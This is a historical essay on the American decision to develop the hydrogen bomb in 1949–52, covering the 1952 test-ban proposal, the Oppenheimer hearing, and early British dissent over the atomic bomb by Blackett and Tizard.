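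The advocates also answered the moral objection. McMahon saw no ethical difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage, and cited the wartime raids on Hamburg and Tokyo alongside Hiroshima. He accused the opponents of inconsistency for calling the Super a terrible new kind of weapon while saying it would add little to the existing arsenal. Strauss reminded Truman that some GAC members had themselves recommended thermonuclear research in 1945.

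McMahon's charge of inconsistency doesn't quite succeed. A bomb can kill far more civilians than its predecessors and still add little military value if few targets are large enough for it. McMahon acknowledged that the opponents could find only two or three Soviet cities of that size, and gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles. He then proposed other targets, including fleets, armies in the field and the Caucasian oil fields. This directly answered the GAC's claim that no one could use the Super on military targets alone, though he did not show that these targets needed so large a bomb. The chiefs merely asserted that military considerations "decisively outweigh" moral ones.

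One of the opponents' worries had also weakened. On 9 November the AEC had warned that as few as ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. On 25 November Strauss reported that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds.

The advocates did not address Oppenheimer's fear that an American success would speed up the Soviet programme. They also said little about what the United States would gain once both countries had the weapon. McMahon agreed that arms races lead to war and that American cities were the most exposed, but he concluded that getting the Super first offered "a chance of saving ourselves".

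He did discuss the conditional restraint that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, but dismissed it as dependence on "a mere paper pledge". He conceded that the blast of a Soviet test would probably reveal itself, but argued that detecting it would not help if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up. This was a fair objection to relying on test detection, although it had less force if American theoretical work continued under the pledge. In his letter, Strauss did not mention the secret approach to Moscow that he and Dean had recommended on 9 November. He now wanted the AEC to proceed at the highest priority, subject only to the views of the Defense and State Departments.

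### The special committee, the leaks and the Joint Chiefs

Ten days after receiving the AEC's memorandum, Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. The three met only twice. Bundy describes the first meeting as so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with the other two separately. Their staffs did little to help. AEC officials wanted to know what military use the Super would have, but the Pentagon was slow to answer. Truman's naval aide had suggested a working staff of people such as Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but none of them served on it.

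Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, and at first he shared their dismay at the prospect of a much larger arms race. But his advisers all told him to assume that the Soviet Union was developing a hydrogen bomb, and he could not see why American restraint would change that. He concluded that the United States had to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and he recognised that success would probably lead straight to production.

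Meanwhile the secret was getting out. A senator had mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but almost nobody noticed for nearly three weeks. In mid-January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop and the *New York Times* reporter James Reston published fuller accounts. They did not take sides, but Truman was furious with the Alsops and pressed for a quick decision.

On 13 January the Joint Chiefs completed a paper answering the GAC's military arguments, and Johnson sent it straight to Truman instead of taking it through the special committee. The chiefs wanted a clear determination to be second to none, but they did not ask for a crash programme. On 19 January Truman let Acheson know that the paper "made good sense" and that he wanted the committee's report soon, because public discussion was spreading.

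George Kennan finished his dissent a day too late; the final version is dated 20 January. On 3 November he had given Acheson his early thinking on the control of atomic energy and, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), described the study as unfinished. On 24 January Hickerson, a State Department colleague, was still forwarding his comments on a draft for Acheson's attention.

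Kennan thought that before deciding on the Super, the government should settle whether it held nuclear weapons only to deter and answer a nuclear attack or intended to rely on them in any major war. He favoured the former, with a commitment not to use them first. If the country came to rely on them, he argued in a passage quoted in *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), it would be "difficult if not impossible to do anything else" when war came. His argument went beyond the GAC's because it applied to fission bombs too. It was also harder to act on, since American war plans already depended on those bombs.

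### Seven minutes on 31 January

The special committee held its second meeting on 31 January 1950. Acheson had brought a draft that recommended going ahead, and he had made a concession to each of the others. For Johnson, he dropped a paragraph saying that the government would decide on development separately and later. For Lilienthal, he added a general review of military and foreign policy. Lilienthal had hoped to use such a review to delay the bomb, but the order to proceed would now come before the review began.

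The three men then took their two-page recommendation to Truman. According to Bundy, who relies on Acheson's assistant Gordon Arneson, the meeting lasted seven minutes and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. Lilienthal had agreed to the recommendation but began to explain his misgivings, and Truman cut him short. In his journals, Lilienthal compared the experience to saying no to a steamroller.

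In Arneson's account, which probably came from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice." All five AEC commissioners had told him in November that the Soviet Union probably could, yet three of them had still advised against the bomb. The commissioners disagreed about whether a Soviet Super would require an American one, and nobody seems to have argued that point in the seven-minute meeting.

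Truman had been inclined this way for some time. In his memoirs, quoted in Central College's *Fission or Fusion* (2019), he wrote that without international control of atomic energy "our country had to be ahead of any possible competitors." Someone who held that principle would need little persuading once the experts agreed that a competitor could succeed.

### What Truman ordered, and when Fuchs confessed

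Truman's January order was narrower than the headlines suggested. The *New York Times* ran "Truman Orders Hydrogen Bomb Built" the next morning, but Truman had directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the AEC and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together. His letter to Lilienthal, described in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), also asked that officials release no further information. Publicly, he said only that he had told the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman, 1950).

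The larger decision followed within six weeks. In late February the Joint Chiefs asked for all-out development. In March the special committee sent Truman a second report (included in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*), and he secretly ordered an all-out effort. He wanted officials to prepare to make the bomb's materials in quantity before any test had shown that it would work.

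Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, confessed in Britain on 27 January 1950. Truman had endorsed the chiefs' position by 19 January, and Bundy judges that the confession came too late to affect the decision of 31 January. HISTORY.com's *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) presents Fuchs's exposure, together with the Soviet test, as one of the events that led to the announcement, but the dates don't support including Fuchs. The confession mattered more in March. By then officials knew that someone familiar with the early American work on the Super had been passing information to Moscow, and the chiefs had a new reason to fear that the United States was behind.

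### Did Truman make a choice?

In an influential 1961 article, *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide without Actually Choosing*, the political scientist Warner Schilling argued that Truman made the smallest decision available. The order allowed work to continue, postponed the question of production and gave each faction something. It therefore spared the government from choosing between conflicting aims, such as staying ahead of the Soviet Union and avoiding a more dangerous arms race.

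The wording of the order supports him, as does the policy review that became the Cold War strategy paper *NSC 68* (National Security Council, 1950). Its opening pages quote the special committee asking whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about stockpiling and using the weapon. The committee recommended the programme despite recognising this problem.

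The GAC and the AEC had both told Truman that nobody could establish the Super's feasibility without building and exploding one. An order to determine feasibility was therefore an order to develop and test a bomb. Acheson understood this, and Johnson had made sure that the paragraph reserving the later decision was removed. Truman, too, had reached a firm view by 19 January. The process looks more like a way to choose early without comparing the alternatives than a way to avoid choosing.

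Bundy complains more strongly than others that nobody offered President Truman an option between renouncing the hydrogen bomb and racing to build it. He thinks Truman was right, on the evidence before him, to reject unilateral restraint. The middle option he describes is a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each side would watch for the other's explosions from outside its borders, and theoretical work would continue. He calls this the essence of what Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

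Bundy overstates the point a little. In one sentence of its memorandum, the AEC had told Truman that two GAC members would forgo the bomb only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. Dean and Strauss had recommended secret diplomacy, and Smyth new negotiations. So Truman had several intermediate options in writing by 9 November. But he never had anyone to work one out in detail or argue for it, and Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. Bundy acknowledges that Stalin might well have refused, but the American government did not try to find out.

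*Super Bomb* (2019), Schilling's later book with Ken Young, puts more emphasis on conflict between organisations protecting their programmes and influence. Such conflict explains much of the process. The Pentagon withheld its views until its chiefs had agreed on them, staff members kept to their agencies' agendas, and Johnson bypassed the committee he sat on. The Air Force also disliked Oppenheimer's support for tactical weapons and air defence, which competed with its bombers for money and fissionable material. Organisational interests are less useful for predicting which side people took. The AEC's commissioners disagreed with each other, and Acheson, whose department had no bomb programme to defend, eventually agreed with the chiefs.

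Domestic politics also played a part. The Communists had just won in China, Republicans were asking who had "lost" it, and in January a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of lying about his contacts with a Soviet spy. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly if Truman refused a crash programme. Bundy doubts that any president could have renounced the Super and escaped undamaged if the Soviet Union had then appeared to succeed. Still, the surviving evidence connects politics more clearly to the timing of Truman's decision than to what he decided. On 19 January he gave the chiefs' military argument as the reason to approve the programme and cited the spread of public discussion as a reason to hurry.

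### What secrecy changed

Very few people took part in the decision. Congress as a whole did not debate it, and the public had about two weeks of informed press coverage. Secrecy also kept information from the participants. Kennan, who was advising on whether the country needed a bigger bomb, never knew or asked how many fission bombs it had or how powerful they were.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep everything about the project a military secret at the highest classification. Most others in the dispute disagreed. The AEC's commissioners all thought public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and the GAC had wanted to declassify enough to explain its position. McMahon proposed that Truman address the United Nations about the Super. Supporters and opponents of the Super both seem to have expected the public to agree with them.

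McMahon was probably closer to the truth. When Truman announced his decision, Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control in 1946, called it wise, and Representative Henry Jackson said the President had "no other alternative". Bundy's claim that there was "no audible complaint" about how Truman had decided is too sweeping. Galison and Bernstein report that many scientists deplored the secrecy and the closed process, and The Nation's retrospective, *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb*, notes that the magazine's editors argued against the bomb. But these objections did not grow into a political movement that could threaten the decision. A few months of open debate in the winter of 1949–50, soon after the Soviet test, would more likely have strengthened the advocates' majority than overturned it.

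Openness might have done more to help the neglected alternatives. Soon after the announcement, the physicist Hans Bethe and eleven colleagues publicly urged the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning and supported the decision to proceed, thought the State Department should probably argue for the idea. Nobody put it to Truman, either during the secret debate or afterwards. By the end of the winter, the military's insistence on usable nuclear superiority had pushed the idea aside.

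## After the decision: the 1952 test and whether the committee was right

### The Teller–Ulam idea and the committee's change of mind

Truman's order of March 1950 committed the United States to a bomb that nobody knew how to build. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and a colleague then calculated that the existing design would need far more tritium than Teller had hoped. That summer Ulam and Fermi, who had returned to Los Alamos to help, found that the fusion reaction would probably not spread along the cylinder of deuterium even if ignited.

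Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found another way. In outline, the fission bomb strongly compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the idea came during the final calculations for George, a test the laboratory fired at Eniwetok that spring. George was meant only to show that a thermonuclear reaction could proceed under ideal conditions. York also corrects the folklore that the invention was to replace liquid deuterium with lithium deuteride, a solid that is much easier to handle. Physicists had thought of that substitution several years earlier.

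In June 1951 Oppenheimer chaired a meeting at Princeton where AEC commissioners, GAC members and weapons physicists reviewed the new design. Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, later testified that everyone there was enthusiastic, including Oppenheimer. The committee did not try again to stop the programme.

Oppenheimer explained the change at his security hearing in 1954. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" whose technical weakness made it possible to argue also against wanting the bomb even if it worked. He could not imagine the committee writing its report in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951.

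The new design did not make the bomb less destructive, so if the committee was right to call it a potential weapon of genocide in 1949, it was still one in 1951. But three practical things had changed. The bomb now looked feasible, it no longer threatened to use up so much plutonium, and if Americans had found a good design, Soviet physicists might find it too. The Soviet risk could reasonably lead someone to give up on unilateral restraint without changing their moral opinion. The first two changes suggest that the 1949 advice depended more on technical doubt than its language implied. Advisers who argue both that a weapon shouldn't be built and that it may not be feasible lose the second argument when engineers succeed, and the first may persuade fewer people on its own.

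When Oppenheimer testified in 1954, he was answering a charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make his conversion sound complete. Galison and Bernstein warn that historians who rely too heavily on the hearing's transcript turn a series of reversals into a story of two fixed camps. Oppenheimer reversed himself again within a year of the Princeton meeting, when he led a second attempt at restraint.

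### The 1952 panel and the proposal for a test ban

In April 1952 Acheson's State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The other members were Vannevar Bush, who had directed American weapons research during the war; Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency; John Dickey, president of Dartmouth College; and Joseph Johnson, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McGeorge Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, was its secretary. The department wanted advice on disarmament talks at the United Nations and had not asked whether to test a hydrogen bomb.

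The subject came up anyway on 6 May, near the end of a long discussion with officials. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Dulles suggested testing Soviet good faith by having each side open a single factory to neutral inspectors. Bush then described a way to test their sincerity without inspectors. The United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, and would then see for itself whether the Soviets kept their word. He stressed that he meant this as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

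John Ferguson of the policy planning staff disliked the idea. American diplomats were arguing at the United Nations that every disarmament agreement must begin with disclosure and verification on the ground. He said that if the United States offered an agreement without inspection, many people would conclude that inspection was not essential. The meeting still agreed that the proposal deserved careful consideration.

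Later that month the panel decided to propose postponing the first full-scale test, which the AEC had planned for 1 November. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*, a collection of official papers, includes the memorandum that the panel submitted around the beginning of September. The panel mainly argued that the test was the point of no return. Before a test, neither government could be certain that such a bomb would work. If an American test succeeded, the United States would want to stockpile the weapon, and the Soviet Union, knowing that it was possible, would urgently want to match it. Testing was also the only stage of development that the other side could detect from outside, so an agreement limited to tests would not need inspectors on Soviet soil.

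The panel also gave military reasons for delay. The United States and Western Europe had more targets large enough for a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did. The Soviet Union had less fissionable material, and hydrogen bombs would let it cause more destruction with that supply. Soviet scientists might also learn something about the American design by collecting radioactive debris from the test. The American lead in fission bombs was large enough to make a delay acceptable.

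The proposal resembled the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949, but by the autumn of 1952 engineers were assembling an American device on a Pacific island. McMahon's fear of being too far behind to catch up therefore had much less basis. If the Soviet Union had broken the agreement, the United States could probably have fired its own device within months.

Detecting an explosion was fairly easy, but a ban of this kind would still have required the two governments to agree on how much fusion made a test a violation. The United States had already tested a boosted bomb at Eniwetok in 1951. Other designs lay between a boosted bomb and a true hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union was working on one of them.

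### Two kinds of delay, and two refusals

The test was planned for three days before the presidential election of 4 November, in which Truman was not running. Bush told Acheson that it was wrong to hand an incoming president an accomplished fact of this size. Some officials separately wanted to delay the test by a couple of weeks, only to keep it out of the election. That delay would have done nothing for arms control, but the two requests were easy to confuse. A State Department memorandum of September, printed beside Lay's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), said there was no "necessary connection" between the election and either the panel's work or American diplomacy at the United Nations. It also warned against any step that might make the United States lose its initiative there.

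The panel was unsure whether to submit a report, and Dulles discussed the question with Acheson on 2 September. According to a record in the Truman Library (1952), the panel feared that journalists such as the Alsop brothers might keep prying until the contents leaked.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, made the main case against a ban. He argued that the Soviet Union would use the time to catch up and then break the agreement by testing. He doubted that detection from outside would always be good enough, and he believed Soviet leaders would never admit inspectors. He also thought that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten them into accepting disarmament. Nitze's first point was reasonable, although it assumed that American weapons work would make no progress in the meantime. The United States did gain a lead of about three years, but it did not produce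 the disarmament agreement he had thought possible.

The Pentagon was even less receptive. In a 1952 memorandum that the State Department later published, the Defense Department argued that about a hundred deliverable thermonuclear weapons would have the greatest military significance, and that it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union had them first. In October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, now Secretary of Defense, dismissed the panel's proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

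Truman never saw the panel's request, so Acheson and Lovett were the ones who overruled it. In his essay in The New York Review of Books, Bundy writes that Acheson was almost surely right that the programme's technical success and political support had made it unstoppable by then.

The proposal for a shorter delay did reach Truman. Bundy writes that Truman saw it as letting politics affect national security. Hewlett and Duncan's history of the AEC adds that he would have been glad if the technicians had found a reason of their own to wait. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert flew to Eniwetok to look for one, but the weather forecast favoured going ahead on the planned date.

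### Mike, King, Bravo and the Soviet tests

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Approval for Operation Ivy* gave two purposes for the November tests: to "produce, if possible, and study a full scale thermonuclear reaction", and to prove a very large fission weapon that the armed forces wanted. Hans Bethe had proposed the fission bomb as a substitute for the Super, but it became a backup in case the Super failed.

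The thermonuclear device, called Mike, weighed roughly 80 tons and used liquid deuterium, so no aircraft could carry it. Officials had expected a yield of about 5 megatons and got more than 10. The AEC reported to President-elect Eisenhower that the island used for the test was "missing", as Hewlett and Holl describe at the start of *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

The table compares the main tests. The fourth column gives blast area by the 2/3-power rule, with a 20-kiloton bomb as the unit.

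| Date | Test | Yield | Blast area (20-kiloton bomb = 1) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10.4 megatons | 65 | First full test of the Teller–Ulam design, too heavy to deliver |
| 16 November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | 9 | Fission only, deliverable |
| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" (USSR) | about 400 kilotons | 7 | Mixed fission and fusion, with limited yield |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | 83 | Teller–Ulam design with solid fuel, adaptable for aircraft |
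| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | 1.6 megatons | 19 | Similar to the Teller–Ulam design, dropped from an aircraft |

Americans called the Soviet test of August 1953 "Joe 4", and people have argued ever since about whether it was a hydrogen bomb. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* (1954) lists it as "the first Russian H-bomb", which makes the race look very close, since it came only nine months after Mike and half a year before an American device that an aircraft could drop. York says it was not a superbomb, because it used a large amount of fissionable material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and its yield was probably lower than King's. The proper comparison with Mike and Bravo is the Soviet test of November 1955, which came three years after Mike and nearly 21 months after Bravo (York gives ten months, evidently a slip).

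The GAC's technical forecasts of 1949 did well against these results. The members had given better than even odds of a weapon within five years, and Mike worked in three, although by a method they had not foreseen. The energy of Mike and Bravo and the area they damaged also fell within the ranges the members had predicted. They were right to worry about radioactivity, since fallout from Bravo sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

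The committee's worst technical mistake was to see "no chance" that small hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to fission weapons. By the early 1960s the most numerous American missile warheads were hydrogen bombs of about a megaton or less, and later ones were smaller. The committee's argument that the bomb was too big for purely military targets fits Bravo well, but not most of the thermonuclear weapons the two countries later built.

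### York's case that waiting would have been safe

Strauss believed that Truman's decision had come just in time. If the United States had started only after a successful Soviet test, he wrote, there was "no reason to believe" that it would have had time to catch up. York checked this claim against the dates. He knew the subject firsthand as the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government opened in 1952 after Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory.

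York imagines that in January 1950 the United States forgoes the Super and the Soviet Union ignores its example. The Americans follow the rest of the GAC's advice by continuing theoretical studies, developing boosted bombs and improving their fission weapons. They test King in November 1952 or possibly earlier, since it doesn't have to wait for Mike as it did in reality. When the Soviet Union explodes Joe 4 in August 1953, it has only caught up with the largest American bomb.

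American monitors would have seen at once that Joe 4 was partly thermonuclear, and York has no doubt that Washington would have responded with a huge programme. Mike came 33 months after Truman's announcement, and the same interval after Joe 4 would put an American superbomb test in the spring of 1956. York thinks it could have come as early as September 1955, because a programme begun after Joe 4 would have had several more years of theory, results from the booster tests and much better computers to draw on.

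He then considers two dates for the Soviet superbomb. In his "worst plausible" world it arrives in November 1955, as it really did, and the two countries get the bomb within a few months of each other. That gap would matter little, because it takes several years to turn one successful test into many weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In his "most probable" world the Soviet test slips to 1957 or 1958, because Soviet physicists never learn from Mike that something much better than Joe 4 is possible. The United States then keeps a substantial lead despite having waited.

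York argues that even if the Soviet Union had taken the lead in hydrogen bombs, the American stock of fission bombs, plus a few of the large King fission bombs, would have been enough. Declassified figures support him. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons at the end of 1953 and 2,422 at the end of 1955, when the Soviet Union had an estimated 200.

York also describes a better outcome, in which nobody invented the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. They were more interested in arms limitation than Truman and Stalin. York put the odds of success at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

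The weakest part of this account is the American invention. York says the George test played a key role in it, but George was part of the effort that the government in his hypothetical forgoes. A crash programme beginning in August 1953 might have taken a few months or several years to find the answer. If it had taken a year longer than York's later estimate, the Soviet Union would have been the only country with a proven superbomb for about a year and a half. The stockpile figures suggest that this would not have put American survival at risk. But Soviet leaders could have used the bomb to threaten Europe, and York's argument does not address that risk because it is about the military balance.

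Bundy accepts York's technical case and calls Strauss's conclusion "almost surely nonsense". He rejects York's case only because a president who waited would have suffered political damage at home. This objection doesn't show that waiting was dangerous for the country, but it helps explain why no president was likely to try it.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

The GAC majority had hoped that American restraint would make a Soviet hydrogen bomb less likely. Russian documents that became available after 1991 offer little support for that hope. Soviet physicists sent their government a proposal for a thermonuclear weapon in December 1945. In June 1948 the government set up a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm, and a young member, Andrei Sakharov, soon thought of the design that became Joe 4. This all happened before the Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb and well before Truman's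 announcement.

The Soviet government did not approve the development of two thermonuclear designs until 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing fits Oppenheimer's fear that an American programme would spur a Soviet one, but the Soviet government might have taken the same step that year anyway. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation at any stage. The documents show that the Soviet Union did not begin thermonuclear research in response to Truman, but they don't show how fast the work would have gone without his decision.

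Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from pursuing it. They would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, he wrote, and would have exploited it as soon as they could. He was writing decades later, as the most famous Soviet dissident, and had no motive to flatter Stalin or defend American hawks. But in 1950 he was a junior physicist with no part in high policy, so his account is an informed judgement of the regime's character, not a report of anything Stalin said about a ban. It counts heavily against unilateral restraint but is less decisive about a mutual test ban, which Stalin could have accepted without trusting anyone.

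Newer evidence also weakens York's "most probable" world. In the spring of 1954 Soviet physicists worked out their own version of the Teller–Ulam idea. York thought that debris from Mike might have helped them, but Soviet veterans later recalled that their attempts to collect and analyse it had failed, and historians now mostly believe them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) makes the case for York's view in more detail. Its strongest evidence is a parallel case, in which British scientists learned the key to the design by analysing debris that the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test.

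Knowing the American results may still have helped the Soviets. Their breakthrough came within weeks of Bravo, when the world had learned that the Americans could make explosions far larger than Joe 4. A Soviet superbomb in 1955 or 1956 seems more likely than York allowed, but his wider conclusion still holds because he had also tested it against the 1955 date.

### Whether there was a missed chance

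In hindsight, Bundy favoured a ban on thermonuclear tests. He writes that it was "then or never", because a ban could keep these weapons out of the world only if it took effect before they existed. A reviewer of his later work in The New York Review of Books calls the ban the "neglected alternative" and observes that both the scientists who wanted no hydrogen bomb and the cold warriors who wanted one had disregarded it.

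Bundy partly blames Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer understood the Fermi–Rabi idea well in the autumn of 1949, but he warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. Bundy suspects that disgust with the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss then pushed Oppenheimer into a sweeping opposition that was easier to defeat. This reading is plausible, though Bundy admits he cannot prove it.

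Bundy writes about the 1952 attempt that he knows of only one man after Fermi and Rabi, Bush, who saw the point and acted on it vigorously. Bundy does not mention that he himself was secretary of the panel that took up Bush's idea. His account benefits from inside knowledge, but he is judging a cause he once worked for.

The historian Barton Bernstein studied the 1952 episode most closely, in his 1989 article *Crossing the Rubicon: A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?* He found that the panel had almost no allies left. Some of the 1949 opponents had lost their influence, and others now supported the bomb. He has little doubt that Truman would also have refused. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet project, doubts that Stalin would have responded well to a proposal.

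So the chance was small, and probably smaller in Washington than anyone could see at the time. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the United States could safely have made the offer, since it had a large stockpile, a working method of detection and a device almost ready to fire. Archives are unlikely to show how the Soviet Union would have replied, because it never received an offer. Arguments from Stalin's character are also less conclusive for 1952 than for 1949, because he died in March 1953, four months after Mike, and his successors would have had to decide whether to test Joe 4 and break the agreement.

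### Oppenheimer's hearing

By 1952 some officials and journalists were saying that the opponents of the bomb had delayed it. In May of that year Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, tried to correct what he called two widespread errors. He denied that the programme had gone more slowly since January 1950 than was technically feasible, and that the Soviet Union could have reached a usable weapon by straightforward development of what Klaus Fuchs had told it in 1946. His first point fits the chronology, because the programme lacked a workable idea until early 1951, and a larger staff would not necessarily have found one sooner. The accusation survived, and in 1954 Time wrote of "evidence of further delay" after Truman's order.

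In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the AEC, now chaired by Strauss, sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives whom the government had known about for years. The last was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. His accusers also used the 1952 proposal to delay the test against him.

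A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Bush told the board that no board should judge a man's fitness to serve his country by whether he had expressed strong opinions. He defended the 1952 proposal and said that the people who had pushed the test through without first seeking an agreement "have a great deal to answer for". Teller testified that he would feel more secure if public matters rested in hands other than Oppenheimer's.

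The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had kept secrets well, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "disturbing", mainly because he had not supported it enthusiastically. Gordon Gray, the chairman, declared that Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb was irrelevant in itself, but held that anyone who advised on such matters must be genuinely convinced that the country could not accept "less than the strongest possible offensive capabilities". As Bundy remarks, Eisenhower would have failed this test. The test would also disqualify any adviser who might recommend forgoing a weapon.

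The AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's clearance was due to expire anyway. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, dissented. The majority gave different reasons, citing defects of character and his associations, and Strauss denied that the advice of 1949 had counted against Oppenheimer. That denial is hard to accept in full, given what was in the letter of charges and who had pressed the case. But Oppenheimer had also admitted that he lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, so his enemies had more than his advice to use against him.

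Oppenheimer never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. In 1963 the AEC gave him its Fermi Award. The AEC's chairman by then was Glenn Seaborg, the GAC member who had missed the October 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer died in 1967 with the AEC's decision on his clearance still in force. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated that decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

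## Britain's atomic bomb, 1945–1949: the dissent of Blackett and Tizard

Two of Britain's leading defence scientists advised their government not to have its own atomic bomb. Patrick Blackett did so in November 1945, fourteen months before ministers formally decided to build one, and Henry Tizard in 1949, when work on the plants was well under way. Each man dissented as an individual, whereas Oppenheimer opposed the Super as part of a committee, the GAC.

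Both men had been involved in Britain's early work on the bomb. In 1940 Tizard received a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. The calculation led to the Maud Committee, which in July 1941 recommended building the weapon as fast as possible. Blackett, a member of the committee, agreed that a bomb was feasible but doubted that Britain could make one by 1943, and he wanted to bring in the Americans. By 1943 the British had merged their project with the American one.

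### What Attlee asked his advisers to do

Clement Attlee became Prime Minister in July 1945, and on 21 August he told the House of Commons that he was appointing an Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the bomb project during the war, would chair it. Its other members included the head of the army, the top official at the Foreign Office, a senior Treasury official and several scientists, among them Blackett and James Chadwick, who had led the British team at Los Alamos. Almost half of the committee worked for the government, whereas the GAC consisted entirely of outsiders.

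The parliamentary record, Hansard (1945), shows some confusion about the committee's job. Winston Churchill, then Leader of the Opposition, asked whether it was "on the purely technical side", and Attlee said it was. When Churchill pressed him, Attlee said the government would decide policy but the committee would also advise on "the general background of the whole subject."

The committee's written terms of reference were broader still. It was to advise on what Britain should do to develop atomic energy "for military or industrial purposes" and to propose how to handle the subject internationally (quoted in Alton, Weiskittel and Latham-Jackson, 1979, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett*). In October, when an MP asked whether the government would give due weight to scientists' views on sharing atomic research, Attlee cited the committee as proof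 that the government wanted to (Hansard, 1945).

### Blackett's memorandum

In "Atomic Energy. An immediate policy for Great Britain", Blackett argued that Britain should unilaterally forgo atomic bombs because making them would lower its security and divert scarce resources from more urgent needs. A colleague who read the draft in October warned him that it was "unduly provocative" and that he would be "more likely to effect a sale" if he watered it down.

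In September Blackett had written a short paper on how the bomb would affect the Soviet Union's ability to defend itself, with an appendix on how many bombs it would take to have a decisive effect in a major war. He developed his argument in a 1948 book. According to a review published by Caltech, he started from the bombing of Germany, where more than a million tons of ordinary bombs had not caused a decisive collapse.

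As a rough check on this comparison, the cube-root rule for blast implies that a million one-ton bombs could devastate about as much ground as 1,360 atomic bombs of 20 kilotons. The real figure is much lower, because casing accounted for much of a bomb's weight and many bombs fell on open country or existing rubble. But even a tenth of 1,360 is more than twice the American stockpile of January 1949. Blackett was therefore right to doubt that the first atomic arsenals could defeat a very large country by destruction alone.

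His comparison accounts less well for shock, since the bombing of Germany took years and an atomic attack might take days. It also no longer held once the hydrogen bomb existed, because about 22 bombs of 10 megatons would devastate as much ground as the 1,360 smaller ones. Britain was also a much easier target than the Soviet Union. An Admiralty study of September 1945 warned that about fifty atomic bombs could knock the country out as a military base overnight.

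Britain's vulnerability could support the case for or against a British bomb. If having one made a Soviet attack on Britain more likely, Blackett had a strong case against it. Attlee drew the opposite conclusion. He had written in a memorandum to a few colleagues on 28 August that Britain would answer an atomic attack on London by dropping an atomic bomb on "another great city" (quoted in the British Academy's *Chronology*).

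### Was Blackett a layman?

Attlee did not accept Blackett's memorandum. He commented that Blackett was a distinguished scientist but a layman on the political and military problems he was discussing.

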